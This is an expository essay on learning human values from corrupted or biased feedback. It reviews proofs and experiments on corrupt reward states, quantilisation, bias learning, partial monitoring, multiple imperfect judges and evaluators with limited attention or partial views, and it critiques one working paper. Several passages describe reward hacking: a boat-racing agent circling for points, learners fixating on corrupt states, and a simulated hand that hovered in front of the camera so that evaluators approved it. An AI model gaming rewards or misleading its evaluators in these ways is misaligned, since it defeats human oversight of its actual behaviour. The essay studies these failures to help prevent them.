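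Everitt and colleagues consider two Bayesian robots, which start with a probability for each possible world and update it as readings come in. One tries to maximise its readings, so it ends up in the shower. The other treats the readings only as evidence and tries to maximise true reward. They prove that both can have an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, only two of them corrupt, the average regret can be 0.99 out of a possible 1.

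In the proof for the second robot, the robot explores the house and then settles on the state whose reading it considers the best sign of a high true reward, for example the sofa. Another possible world has exactly the same readings, but its sofa has the lowest true reward, 0.01, and its cellar, the state with the lowest reading, has a true reward of 1. Only the sofa and the cellar are corrupt in this world, so it satisfies all the assumptions. The robot can't distinguish it from the world it expected, so it sits on the sofa forever.

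This is a worst-case result. The second robot does as well as possible on average if its starting probabilities are right, but it fails when it is unlucky. More exploring can't help it. Neither can the safe states, because a true reading of how good it is to be in the laboratory doesn't help the robot judge the sofa.

### Letting one state report on another

Nothing contradicts a false reading in the shower because the robot learns about the shower only while standing in it. Everitt and colleagues remove this restriction through decoupled feedback. When the robot is in state $s$, it receives a reading $\hat R_s(s')$ of the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. The reading can be blank if $s$ carries no information about $s'$. A corrupt state may give false readings about any state, but every other state gives only true readings or blanks.

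Let $\mathcal S^{\text{obs}}_{s'}$ be the set of states that carry information about $s'$, and $\mathcal S^{\text{safe}}$ the set of safe states. Everitt and colleagues prove that a robot that can reach every state can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if, for every $s'$,

$$\mathcal S^{\text{obs}}_{s'} \cap \mathcal S^{\text{safe}} \neq \emptyset \quad\text{or}\quad |\mathcal S^{\text{obs}}_{s'}| > 2q.$$

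Each state needs either one safe observer or more than $2q$ observers of any kind. With more than $2q$ observers, the robot takes a majority vote, and the majority is correct because at most $q$ observers can be wrong.

Suppose a robot is in a house with five states: the kitchen, the hall, the study, the garden and the shower. Rewards are 0 or 1, the shower is really worth 0, and at most one state is corrupt. The robot reads the shower's reward as 1 in the shower itself, but as 0 in the kitchen and in the hall. If the shower were worth 1, both the kitchen and the hall would have to be corrupt, which would break the limit of one. The robot can therefore conclude that the shower is worth 0.

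If the agent had readings from only the shower and the kitchen, the two would disagree and it couldn't tell which was false. If two states may be corrupt, it needs readings from all five, because four could split two against two. If three may be corrupt, it would need readings from seven states, but the house has only five, so it needs a safe state instead. If the study is safe and carries information about the shower, a single reading there is enough, regardless of the readings from the other four.

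Everitt and colleagues mention that a robot can sometimes learn from less information by working out which states are corrupt and ignoring them. Suppose again that at most one state is corrupt and that only the shower and the kitchen carry information about the shower. The robot also gets three readings about the garden: 1 in the shower, 0 in the hall and 0 in the study. The hall and the study can't both be corrupt, so the garden's true value is 0 and the shower is the corrupt state. The robot can therefore trust the kitchen's reading about the shower.

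The time bound in the proof is finite but loose. It assumes that the robot moves at random. With five actions and five states all one step apart, the bound is 12,500 steps. After that, the robot knows the true rewards and only has to act on them. Everitt and colleagues prove that the average regret of the Bayesian robot that sat on the sofa now goes to zero.

### Which ways of learning meet the condition

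Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program gets a reward for the state it is in, meets the condition only if the readings are already reliable. Each state has only one observer, itself, and one is greater than $2q$ only if $q$ is 0.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case. A robot and a person act in the same environment, and the robot infers the true reward function from the actions of the person, who knows it. Each choice the person makes carries information about the states he could reach from his current one, so most states have a few observers nearby, but perhaps not more than $2q$.

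Researchers had argued informally about whether such a robot could be misled by its own sensors, since it has no incentive to corrupt its evidence. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which its sensors do mislead it. There are two places, and in the second one the robot always sees the man trying to stay. He may like it there, or he may be trying to leave while the robot's sensors misreport what he does. His attempts succeed half the time in either case, so the outcomes are the same, and the first place offers no evidence about which is true. A robot that considers working sensors more likely than faulty ones will stay in the second place. If he was trying to leave, its regret is as high as it can be. They add that misleading this robot took a much more contrived example than misleading an ordinary reinforcement learner.

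Stories do better in Everitt and colleagues' analysis. A robot could hear or read a story almost anywhere, and a story can describe any situation, so each state could have a great many observers. In the version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning they consider, the robot occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of some situation. If it receives these evaluations in the laboratory, each state can have a safe observer. They conclude that both schemes can solve the problem under reasonably realistic assumptions, and that a robot with several sources of information is probably safest. They note that people also learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

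These verdicts apply to faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the robot is, but human errors often depend on what the robot is learning about. If every storyteller has the same mistaken view of the shower, the robot will get the same false reading in all five rooms, and a unanimous vote will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. They also note that the original impossibility theorem also applies to decoupled feedback if nothing limits the corruption, because the robot can't distinguish a house with no corrupt states from one where all the states are corrupt in a consistent way. The robot can use a safe state or a value of $q$, but it can't learn either from the readings.

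### When no second opinion is available

For a robot that has only ordinary reward readings, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor. The robot explores every state and then, instead of going to the one with the highest reading, picks at random from all the states with readings above some threshold $\delta$. The sofa was a trap because the robot was certain to choose it. With the best choice of threshold, $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, the average regret per step is at most

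$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\right)^2,$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states.

Suppose there are 1,000 states and at most two are corrupt. The threshold is then about 0.955. Since good states are common by assumption, at least 45 states have readings above the threshold, so the robot picks a corrupt one with probability at most 2/45, or about 4%. Its regret is at most 0.09, while the Bayesian robots could have nearly the maximum regret under the same assumptions.

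Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one corrupt square, where the observed reward was 1 but the true reward was 0. Good squares gave a reward of 0.9 and empty ones 0.1. With four good squares, a standard learning algorithm spent almost all its time on the corrupt square and earned an average true reward of 0.009. Quantilising robots earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good square, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38, and the threshold recommended by the formula did worst. The grid had far fewer good squares than the theorem requires, so the guarantee didn't apply.

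Not every kind of randomness works. A robot that goes for the highest reading but occasionally takes a random action can still spend nearly all its time in a corrupt state, if most actions lead there. Quantilisation is also harder when a robot can't stay in one good state. Everitt and colleagues give a general version for that case, but its guarantee is often weak. They also call it impractical because it has to estimate the value of every possible policy.

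Quantilisation may sometimes sacrifice only a modest amount of reward. For example, the boat-racing program scored only about 20% more by circling in the lagoon than it would have with a winning strategy, so Everitt and colleagues expect that a quantilising program could choose among many ways of winning if it gave up about a fifth of its score. This relies on winning strategies being much more common than exploits. Quantilisation therefore needs an assumption about how the good states compare in number with the corrupt ones, even though it needs no trusted reading.

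### Watching people whose goals are known

The man in the kitchen poses a different problem, because his behaviour depends on a decision rule that the robot doesn't know. His sister's remark that he has never been able to resist cake would help, because it describes the rule. The robot could also learn the rule by watching him when his goal is clear. If he wants to catch a flight and still puts off packing until an hour before it leaves, the robot can see that he gives in to whatever is pleasant at the moment. It could then allow for this when it sees him eat cake.

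Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated people. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, but recognised that this doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, with $-R$ in place of $R$. So they added tasks in which they gave the learner the person's reward function. They trained a neural network on those tasks to predict the person's behaviour from the reward function. They then held the network fixed and searched for the reward functions that best explained the person's behaviour on new tasks.

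Shah and colleagues simulated twelve people. One was perfectly rational, five had biases, and the other six were noisy versions of these. One of the biased people resembled the man in world B: he planned to walk to a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way. The environments were grids of 14 by 14 squares. They trained the program on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then had it infer 1,000 unknown ones. Finally, they measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it planned using the inferred rewards.

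| How the program treated the decision rule | Average over all twelve people | Noisy person who gives in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| assumed he was optimal | 67% | 53% |
| assumed he was Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 77% |
| learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 99% |

They also tried learning the decision rule and the rewards together, with no known rewards. This worked nearly as well, at 86%, if they first trained the network to imitate a rational agent, which amounts to assuming that people are roughly rational. Without that step, the score fell to about 3%. Yet the program trained without it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfectly rational person's actions, compared with 62% for the program that had learned from known rewards. Checking its predictions therefore could not have revealed that its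 inferred rewards were almost worthless.

Shah and colleagues compared a neural network, trained on known rewards to learn a person's decision rule, with an exact planning algorithm that assumed the person was rational. The exact algorithm did better only when that assumption was nearly right. For a perfectly rational person, it recovered 98% of the reward and the network recovered 87%. For a person who was rational apart from some noise, the exact algorithm fell to 9% while the network reached 91%, and the averages over all twelve people were 72% and 90%. Shah and colleagues were still cautious about the benefit of learning the decision rule, because they judged that the network lost more by planning poorly than it gained by learning people's biases.

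Later work removed most of the loss. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does not model the decision rule. It trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the reward function behind it. On the grids that Shah and colleagues had used, this recovered nearly all the available reward and did at least as well as the 2019 method for every type of person. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the older method suffered from having to learn a planner first and then work backwards through it. If so, the known rewards already contained enough information.

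They also prove more generally that, with unlimited examples and an optimally trained network that can represent the answer, the inferred reward function converges on the average of the true reward functions that go with the observed behaviour. Acting on that average gives the highest expected reward achievable from observing the behaviour alone.

This guarantee is consistent with the two-world argument because the training examples only add information about how common each world is. Suppose they include many men who talk about dieting and eat cake every night, 70% of them from world A and 30% from world B. For a new man who does the same, the network will estimate that cake is worth 0.7 and fruit 0.3. The robot will buy cake, with an expected regret of 0.3 a day, and will always fail the men from world B.

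In experiments with a simulated robot arm, the method learned from demonstrators who made no attempt to do the task. The arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrators only reached towards the goal, as a person might point. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, the arm scored 0.82 after training on the inferred rewards and 0.90 after training on the true ones. Standard methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less. The network also performed well when demonstrators always reached for a wrong spot, as long as the error was consistent. It did worse with random errors, since these destroy information about the goal.

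These results required a lot of side-information. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 reward labels per task. With 80 tasks, 100 labels per task, and demonstrators who circled a wrong position, the score was 0.50 for reaching a goal and 0.02 for picking up and placing an object. When the labels did not cover parts of the environment, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the arm could exploit without doing the task.

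The results also depend on the new person behaving like those in the training examples. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a robot that had watched the man pack might draw the wrong conclusions about dessert. In both studies, the known rewards came from a simulator. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to apply the method when somebody has to estimate the rewards, for instance from people's stated preferences or facial expressions. To pair a real man's behaviour with his true values, the robot's designers would need another way to find out what those values are.

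### Who interprets the side-information?

When the sister remarks that her brother can't resist cake, her remark is one more piece of human behaviour that the robot has to interpret. She may be teasing him, or she may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to her as well, so for any opinion she might hold about her brother, some decision rule would lead her to say exactly what she said. The robot needs side-information about the sister before it can use what she says about her brother, and that side-information raises the same problem, without end.

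Armstrong addressed this objection when he proposed a source for the missing assumptions. His essay *Figuring out what Alice wants* returns to the poker player who may want Bob's money or Bob himself. Most people would expect to find out which by watching her in other situations, such as when she talks to her closest friends or glimpses Bob's cards. Armstrong argued that this works only because people already share a detailed model of how humans behave. He called value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and suggested extracting this shared model and giving it to the machine.

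A commenter asked how anyone could extract this model without already having a method for learning values. The commenter argued that the assumptions people use to interpret each other are no easier to identify than their values, because they are also hidden in people's heads and behaviour fits many versions of them. Armstrong agreed that they are no easier, but didn't think either problem was insoluble. He also saw a practical advantage in learning how people interpret each other, because it would help the machine with everyone rather than just one person.

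People often imagine a situation and label some outcomes as better or worse. Armstrong proposed to stop the regress by treating these labelled mental models as the raw material of preferences. Two people with the same policy could have different mental models, so the impossibility theorem no longer applies. He acknowledged that this also requires a normative assumption, that the labels correspond to what the person really prefers once a further process has resolved the conflicts between them.

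The commenter found this more specific but still saw gaps. When the man imagines what his sister wants, his head contains a model of her with its own labels, and the machine would have to distinguish those labels from his. Somebody would also have to decide whether reflexes express values. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to read such models within ten years. Armstrong conceded that he had been a bit glib about neuroscience and that this part of the idea was, for now, closer to science fiction. The commenter said he was still more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other.

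### How many trusted bits are enough?

Side-information always rests on some assumption, but a small one might be enough. Suppose the robot can trust some answers to yes-or-no questions about the man's values. If it has narrowed the possibilities down to a reward function $R$ and its negation $-R$, a single bit is enough: whether the man prefers one thing to another. As long as he isn't indifferent between the two, the answer identifies his reward function, because $R$ and $-R$ rank them in opposite orders.

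The degenerate explanations, in which the man values nothing, wants everything he does or hates everything he does, take only a little more. Assume he is really in world B, where he values his health. The robot gets two trusted statements, one about a mistake and one about a good decision:

| Explanation of the man | "Last night's cake was worse for me than fruit" | "Taking my medicine was better than skipping it" |
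|---|---|---|
| he values nothing | excluded | excluded |
| he wants whatever he does | excluded | fits |
| he hates whatever he does | fits | excluded |
| he wants to be ill | excluded | excluded |

Two bits, one confirming a mistake and one confirming a good decision, exclude all four explanations, although no amount of ordinary behaviour could exclude any of them. Two confirmed mistakes or two confirmed good decisions would not have been enough, because each kind alone fails to exclude one of the explanations.

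The robot needs more answers if they are only mostly reliable. If $c = 50$ in Armstrong and Mindermann's result, a preference for simplicity could favor the reversed explanation over the true one by $2^{50}$ to 1. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, it changes the odds by a factor of 9. The true explanation becomes the more likely one once the right answers outnumber the wrong ones by 16. Twenty answers would typically be enough, with 18 right and 2 wrong.

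Ruling out one specific bad explanation is much easier than ruling out every similar one. After the first statement in the table, the robot could still believe that the man wants whatever he does, except that last night's cake was a mistake. It would then buy cake again tonight. Each confirmed mistake makes the explanation longer, because the robot has to add another exception. Confirmed good decisions don't lengthen it, because the explanation already predicts them.

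The number of trusted bits the robot needs therefore depends on how much longer the sensible explanation is initially. If it is 10,000 bits longer and each exception takes 50 bits to describe, the patched explanation can remain simpler until the robot has learned of about 200 mistakes. Both figures are invented, since the real gap is unknown. A single rule such as "he is wrong about dessert" could cover many exceptions. That would keep the patched explanation short for longer, but a robot that believed it would at least stop buying cake, because the explanation would be much more like the sensible one.

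The designers could make the single assumption that whatever the man says before breakfast is true, rather than vouch for 200 statements one at a time. This would give the robot a new trusted bit every morning. The assumption plays the same role as the safe state in Everitt and colleagues' theorem. But if the man still has his friends' approval in mind then, his statements will all be wrong in the same direction, and hearing more of them will only make the robot more confident in its mistake.

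## When human answers are systematically wrong

Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent and each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose the robot asks the man every morning whether cake or fruit would be better for him. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority answer soon becomes reliable, as it did with his sighs. With a 40% chance, the majority answer is more likely to be wrong the longer the robot keeps asking.

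A robot that knew about the 40% could do the opposite of what the majority recommends and perform just as well as it would with honest answers. Someone who is always wrong is even more useful, because one answer settles the question. Systematic error is harmful when the robot doesn't know which way the answers are biased.

### A test for whether feedback is enough

The theory of partial monitoring covers learners who never see the losses their choices cause. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem with two tables. In each round, the learner picks an action $k$ and the environment picks an outcome $j$. The loss table gives the learner's loss, $L_{kj}$, and the feedback table gives what the learner observes, $H_{kj}$. The learner knows both tables in advance but sees only the feedback during play. Regret is measured against the best single action in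 hindsight.

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter that can either guess whether an email is spam or take a fixed loss $c$ to find out.

| The filter's action | Loss if the email is spam | Loss if it isn't | What the filter observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| mark as spam | 0 | 1 | nothing |
| mark as not spam | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| say "don't know" | $c$ | $c$ | which it was |

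To choose well, the filter doesn't need to know the loss of each action. It only needs to estimate the difference between them. For two actions $a$ and $b$, this is possible if the learner can give a score $v$ to each combination of action and feedback such that, for every outcome $j$,

$$\sum_k v(k, H_{kj}) = L_{aj} - L_{bj}.$$

Here the filter can score "don't know, and it was spam" as −1, "don't know, and it wasn't" as +1, and everything else as 0. By trying its actions at random and averaging the scores, with a correction for how often it tries each action, it learns which guess is better overall. A game is globally observable if scores that allow this comparison exist for every pair of actions that might be in competition for the best.

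Local observability is stricter. It lets the scores for $a$ and $b$ use feedback only from those two actions and from any others that are also best whenever $a$ and $b$ tie for best. The learner then loses little by gathering information, because it never has to take an action it already knows to be bad.

### Four rates of regret

Bartók and colleagues show that these conditions determine how fast the worst-case regret must grow with the number of rounds $T$. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms.

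| Type of game | Condition | Regret | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | one action is always best | 0 | 0 |
| easy | locally observable | about $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| hard | only globally observable | about $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| hopeless | not globally observable | proportional to $T$ | 1,000,000 |

No finite game has a rate in between. Either the regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the average per round goes to zero, or the learner keeps losing at a constant rate forever. The 2013 proof left out some games against an adversary. Lattimore and Szepesvári added them and corrected errors in the earlier analyses. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) find the same three non-zero rates when an action's value is a weighted sum of its features and the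 learner doesn't know the weights.

The spam filter can be in any of the four classes. If $c = 0$, it can answer "don't know" every time and lose nothing. If $0 < c \le 1/2$, the game is easy. When the filter is most uncertain and needs to ask, a guess loses 1/2 on average, so asking loses no more than guessing.

If $c$ is above 1/2, asking is always worse than the better guess, and the game becomes hard. Asking $m$ times adds a loss proportional to $m$ and leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt m$ in the filter's estimate, which can add a loss of about $T/\sqrt m$ over all the rounds. The two losses balance when $m$ is about $T^{2/3}$. If the filter cannot ask, the game is hopeless.

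The kitchen has a hopeless game of the same kind. Suppose the man says "lovely" whatever the robot brings home:

| The robot buys | Loss if cake is better for him | Loss if fruit is better | What he says |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 0 | 1 | "lovely" |
| fruit | 1 | 0 | "lovely" |

The scores would have to add up to −1 when cake is better and to +1 when fruit is. But the feedback is the same in both columns, so the scores add up to the same number in both. The two-world argument then shows that the loss is at least half a point a day in one of the two cases.

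Feedback can also be true and detailed but still not enough to show which action is best. Bartók and colleagues give a game with two actions and six outcomes, where the feedback identifies four of the outcomes but can't separate the other two. In kitchen terms, suppose the robot learns after each evening which dessert would have been better. On four evenings in nine it was cake, by 5 points. On the other five it was fruit, by either 3 points or 5, and the robot never finds out which. Over the nine evenings, cake is ahead by 20 points to 15 if the gap was 3, but fruit is ahead by 25 to 20 if it was 5. The robot has to buy one dessert or the other before it knows what kind of evening it will be, and however many evenings it observes, it can't learn which is the better choice overall.

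The same test covers a man whose answers may be misleading. The outcomes then have to describe both what he values and how he answers:

| | Cake is better, honest | Cake is better, misleading | Fruit is better, honest | Fruit is better, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He answers | "cake" | "fruit" | "fruit" | "cake" |
| Loss from cake minus loss from fruit | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The answer "cake" would need a score of −1 in the first column and +1 in the last, so the game is hopeless. Removing either the two misleading columns or the two honest ones makes it easy to learn from him. The robot needs to know whether he is misleading or honest, and it can't learn that from his answers.

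### A claimed rescue

The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes a solution that seems to require less. It studies learning from people's comparisons, as companies do when they fine-tune language models. It claims that biased feedback makes learning slow, and that a flag marking the unreliable contexts is enough to fix this.

In Gaikwad's model, contexts arrive at random and a fraction $\alpha$ of them are hard. The reward functions of two possible worlds, + and −, differ only in the hard contexts. The learner can ask a person which of two actions is better. The answers have a bias of size $\varepsilon$ in hard contexts and are coin flips in the others. Following the best policy for the wrong world loses $\gamma$ on average.

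Theorem 1 says that after $n$ queries, any learner has a worst-case loss of at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

The quantity $\kappa$ measures how much one answer in a hard context helps distinguish the two worlds, and for small $\varepsilon$ it is about $8\varepsilon^2$. The proof adds up this information over the queries. It holds even if the learner chooses its queries adaptively, because only a fraction $\alpha$ of the contexts that arrive are hard, whatever the learner does.

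Theorem 2 gives the learner a flag that says whether a context is hard. The learner waits for flagged contexts, asks its question in each, and goes with the majority. Gaikwad's bound on the expected number of queries that bring the loss down to $\eta$, counting every context the learner has to look at, is

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{\gamma}{\eta}.$$

Suppose the hard contexts are dinner parties, which happen on one evening in 20, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Theorem 1 implies that the robot needs at least about 800 evenings to get the loss down to 1% of $\gamma$. Theorem 2 implies that about 4,600 evenings are enough with the flag, around 230 of which will be parties.

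### Checking the definitions

One line of the set-up determines whether these theorems are about misleading answers. The following check is not in Gaikwad's paper, but it uses only the definitions in the current version.

Gaikwad sets the probability that an answer favours the truly better action at $1/2 + w\varepsilon$, where $w$ is +1 in one world and −1 in the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the man is right 60% of the time in world + and 40% of the time in world −. But the better action changes between the worlds as well. In the simulation that the paper proposes, for instance, the reward function for world − comes from reversing the sign of the other one in hard contexts. The two reversals cancel out:

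| | World + | World − |
|---|---|---|
| Better dessert at parties | cake | fruit |
| Chance of a right answer, by the paper's definition | 60% | 40% |
| So he says "cake" | 60% of the time | 60% of the time |
| Chance of a right answer, as the proofs require | 60% | 60% |
| So he says "cake" | 60% of the time | 40% of the time |

By the paper's definition, his answers have the same distribution in both worlds. Each answer therefore gives zero information instead of $\kappa(\varepsilon)$, and the loss in some world is at least $\gamma/2$ however many queries the robot makes. Theorem 1 is still true but far too weak, because its bound approaches zero as $n$ grows. Theorem 2 is false, because the flag goes up at the same parties in both worlds and the majority vote at those parties favors cake in both. After 230 parties, the robot would be nearly certain that the man values cake, even in world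 −, where he does not.

The proofs instead assume that answers favour a given action with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $1/2 - \varepsilon$ in the other, which happens if the man is slightly more likely to answer truthfully than not in both. Theorems 1 and 2 make sense under this assumption, but his answers are then honest and only weakly informative. Theorem 1 becomes an ordinary bound on sample size, like the one for the man who sighs after his cake slightly more often in one world than in the other.

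On this reading, the flag doesn't overcome a barrier either. The proof of Theorem 1 also applies to a learner that has the flag, and Gaikwad notes that the two bounds depend on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way. The flag can still reduce the number of answers needed. A learner that didn't know which contexts mattered and pooled all the answers would dilute the signal with coin flips, and could need around $1/\alpha$ times as many answers (20 times in the example). But Gaikwad doesn't prove that every learner without the flag has this problem.

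Gaikwad describes how to run the simulations but reports no results. Running them might not have revealed the mistake, because the proposed measurements of true reward use only world +, where the answers lean towards the truth. Gaikwad calls the paper open to revision and critique, so a later version may correct the mistake.

### Knowing where is not knowing which way

A robot that knows where the man's answers may be wrong can ignore them there. This helps if the robot has another source of evidence or a safe compromise. For example, it could buy the fruit tart for every party, since the tart is a decent choice in either world. The robot would know from the flag when to be careful, but it would never learn which dessert he wanted.

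To correct his answers, the robot has to know whether he is more often right or wrong. It could find out at parties by asking him questions it already knows the right answer to, such as whether he would rather have fresh or rotten fruit. Under the bound that Gaikwad uses for the majority vote, the robot needs 15 such questions to be 99% confident if he is right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. It needs about 230 if the figure is only 60%, so a large bias is easier to correct than a small one. This method, like learning a person's biases from tasks with known goals, works only if his bias has the same direction in the test questions as in the real ones.

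Gaikwad's list of future work includes what is missing here, comparisons that someone has adjudicated separately. Gaikwad suggests using them to estimate the size of the bias, and they would also reveal its direction. Other ideas on the list would only help locate errors, such as training two preference models on different views of the data and flagging the contexts where they disagree. But if the answers at parties all lean the same way, both models will probably learn the same mistake, and that context won't be flagged.

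### Several imperfect judges

Another natural remedy is to ask more people. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how much this can help. Their learner acts for $K$ episodes. After each one, $M$ judges compare what it did with the behaviour of a fixed reference policy, and each says which was better. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's behaviour with some probability $p^*_k$ in episode $k$, while judge $m$ does so with probability $p^m_k$. Shi and colleagues allow the judges to deviate from the ideal in any way, subject to a budget $\omega$ for each of them:

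$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p^m_k - p^*_k| \le \omega.$$

They prove that for any learner there is a case in which its regret is at least of the order of

$$\max\{\sqrt{K/M},\ \omega\}.$$

The first term comes from random error and shrinks with more judges. The second comes from systematic error and doesn't depend on the number of judges, because they may all lean the same way. Shi and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

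Simply pooling the answers and treating them as unbiased can be much worse. A learner of this kind fits the bias along with everything else, becomes overconfident, and may then exploit the biased estimate for many episodes. Shi and colleagues construct a case where its regret is of the order of $\omega\sqrt K$, up to the maximum of $K$. Their own algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to answers from episodes where it was uncertain. For 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the orders of magnitude are:

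| Budget $\omega$ | Average deviation | Floor with 1 judge | Floor with 100 judges | Naive pooling, in a bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With an average deviation of 1%, going from one judge to 100 doesn't lower the floor. A lasting bias is worse, because $\omega$ then grows in proportion to $K$. If the judges are off by 20 percentage points at every party, and one evening in 20 is a party, their average error stays at 1%. Shi and colleagues point out that no method can then guarantee that average regret goes to zero. This is a worst-case result, and some biases do little harm. For example, judges who overrate every long answer by the same amount won't mislead a learner choosing among answers of equal length.

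The budget has to come from outside the data, like Everitt and colleagues' limit on the number of corrupt states, so agreement among the judges is not evidence that $\omega$ is small.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) proves a similar lower bound on loss for a language model choosing among several responses to a prompt. The loss measures how well a rival could do against the algorithm's choice. The proof uses two worlds with different true preferences and the same imperfect judge. The algorithm knows exactly how often the judge would prefer each response to every other, so random error plays no part. Every algorithm still has a case in which its loss is at least proportional to the judge's error.

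### When the evaluator overlooks something

So far the lean in people's answers has been a number that the theorist picks. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models one way it could arise. People who compare two long answers have little time, so they notice whatever is easy to check, such as fluency and length, and may miss a subtle falsehood. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a person picks one option over another are

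$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer.

If people choose two answers about equally often, the usual way of fitting a reward function assigns them about equal rewards. In this model, the answers may instead differ greatly in a way that is hard to see. Xing calls the two cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and proves that records of people's choices can't in general separate reward, attention and default. For example, log-odds of 0.5 could come from a reward difference of 0.5 with full attention ($\beta = 1$), or from a reward difference of 5 with a tenth of the attention ($\beta = 0.1$).

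Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking when most people get every comparison right. Take three answers, A, B and C, that are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the fault in C is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A, so that people make these choices:

| Comparison | Share who pick the better answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 52.5% |
| A against C | 52.5% |
| B against C | 62.2% |

The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a single score and predicts each choice from the difference between two scores. If all three comparisons are equally common, it ranks the answers by their total share of wins. B gets 47.5 + 62.2 = 109.7 and A gets 52.5 + 52.5 = 105, so the model ranks B first. More data would only make the robot more certain of this. Xing gives a similar example and shows that scores can reproduce the choices exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around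 every cycle. Here they are 0.1 from A to B, 0.5 from B to C and −0.1 from C back to A, which sum to 0.5.

Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, and found more than chance would explain. This is evidence that no single score fits the votes, but weaker evidence about attention, because cycles can also arise when voters have different tastes.

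Choosing better questions doesn't solve the problem if people pay no more attention to them. In Xing's analysis, distinguishing a reward difference of $\delta$ from one of $-\delta$ takes on the order of $1/(\beta^2\delta^2)$ answers, so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many answers, and with no attention, no number is enough. Other evidence about how people decide may help more. In a dataset of visual comparisons, Xing found that response times carried information about the size of the difference that was missing from the choices.

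### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People also misjudge behaviour that they can't fully see. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the judgements of people who watched it on video. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and approved, so the training rewarded hovering.

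Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting the approval as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened. If the robot's model of the evaluator includes her mistaken belief that she saw a grasp, the robot can still correctly infer from her approval that she likes grasping.

They assume that the evaluator cares about certain features $\omega$ of the behaviour and gives each a reward $R(\omega)$. The true value of a course of events $\xi$ and her feedback on an observation $o$ are then

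$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega), \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega b_\omega(o)\,R(\omega).$$

Here $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how much of the feature is actually present, and $b_\omega(o)$ is how much of it she believes is present. The robot knows $\lambda$ and $b$ and sees her feedback. From these it has to work out $R$, or at least enough of $R$ to calculate $G$.

Suppose there are two features, grasping and hovering. The evaluator watches a blurred video, thinks each is equally likely, and gives a score of 0.5. From this the robot can infer only that the two rewards add up to 1, so grasping might be worth 1 and hovering 0, or the other way round. She then watches a clearer video, is 80% sure she sees a grasp, and gives 0.8. The two scores give two equations with one solution, in which grasping is worth 1 and hovering 0, so the robot learns her values exactly even though she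 was never certain what she was looking at.

Some ambiguity remains if her beliefs don't vary enough. If the hand sometimes scratches the underside of the ball but no video makes her suspect it, the robot can't learn from her feedback how much she minds scratches. It also can't tell how much she values each of two features if she always believes they occur together. More videos from the same camera don't help in either case, but a second camera or a simulated scene in which the scratch is visible might.

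Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the remaining ambiguity makes no difference to the value of anything that could really happen. They prove that this holds if every combination of features possible in the environment is a weighted sum of combinations that she believes in for some observation. Knowing something about her values in advance can also make a model complete. If the robot can assume that she minds a scratch on the left side as much as one on the right, it needs to see her react to only one of them.

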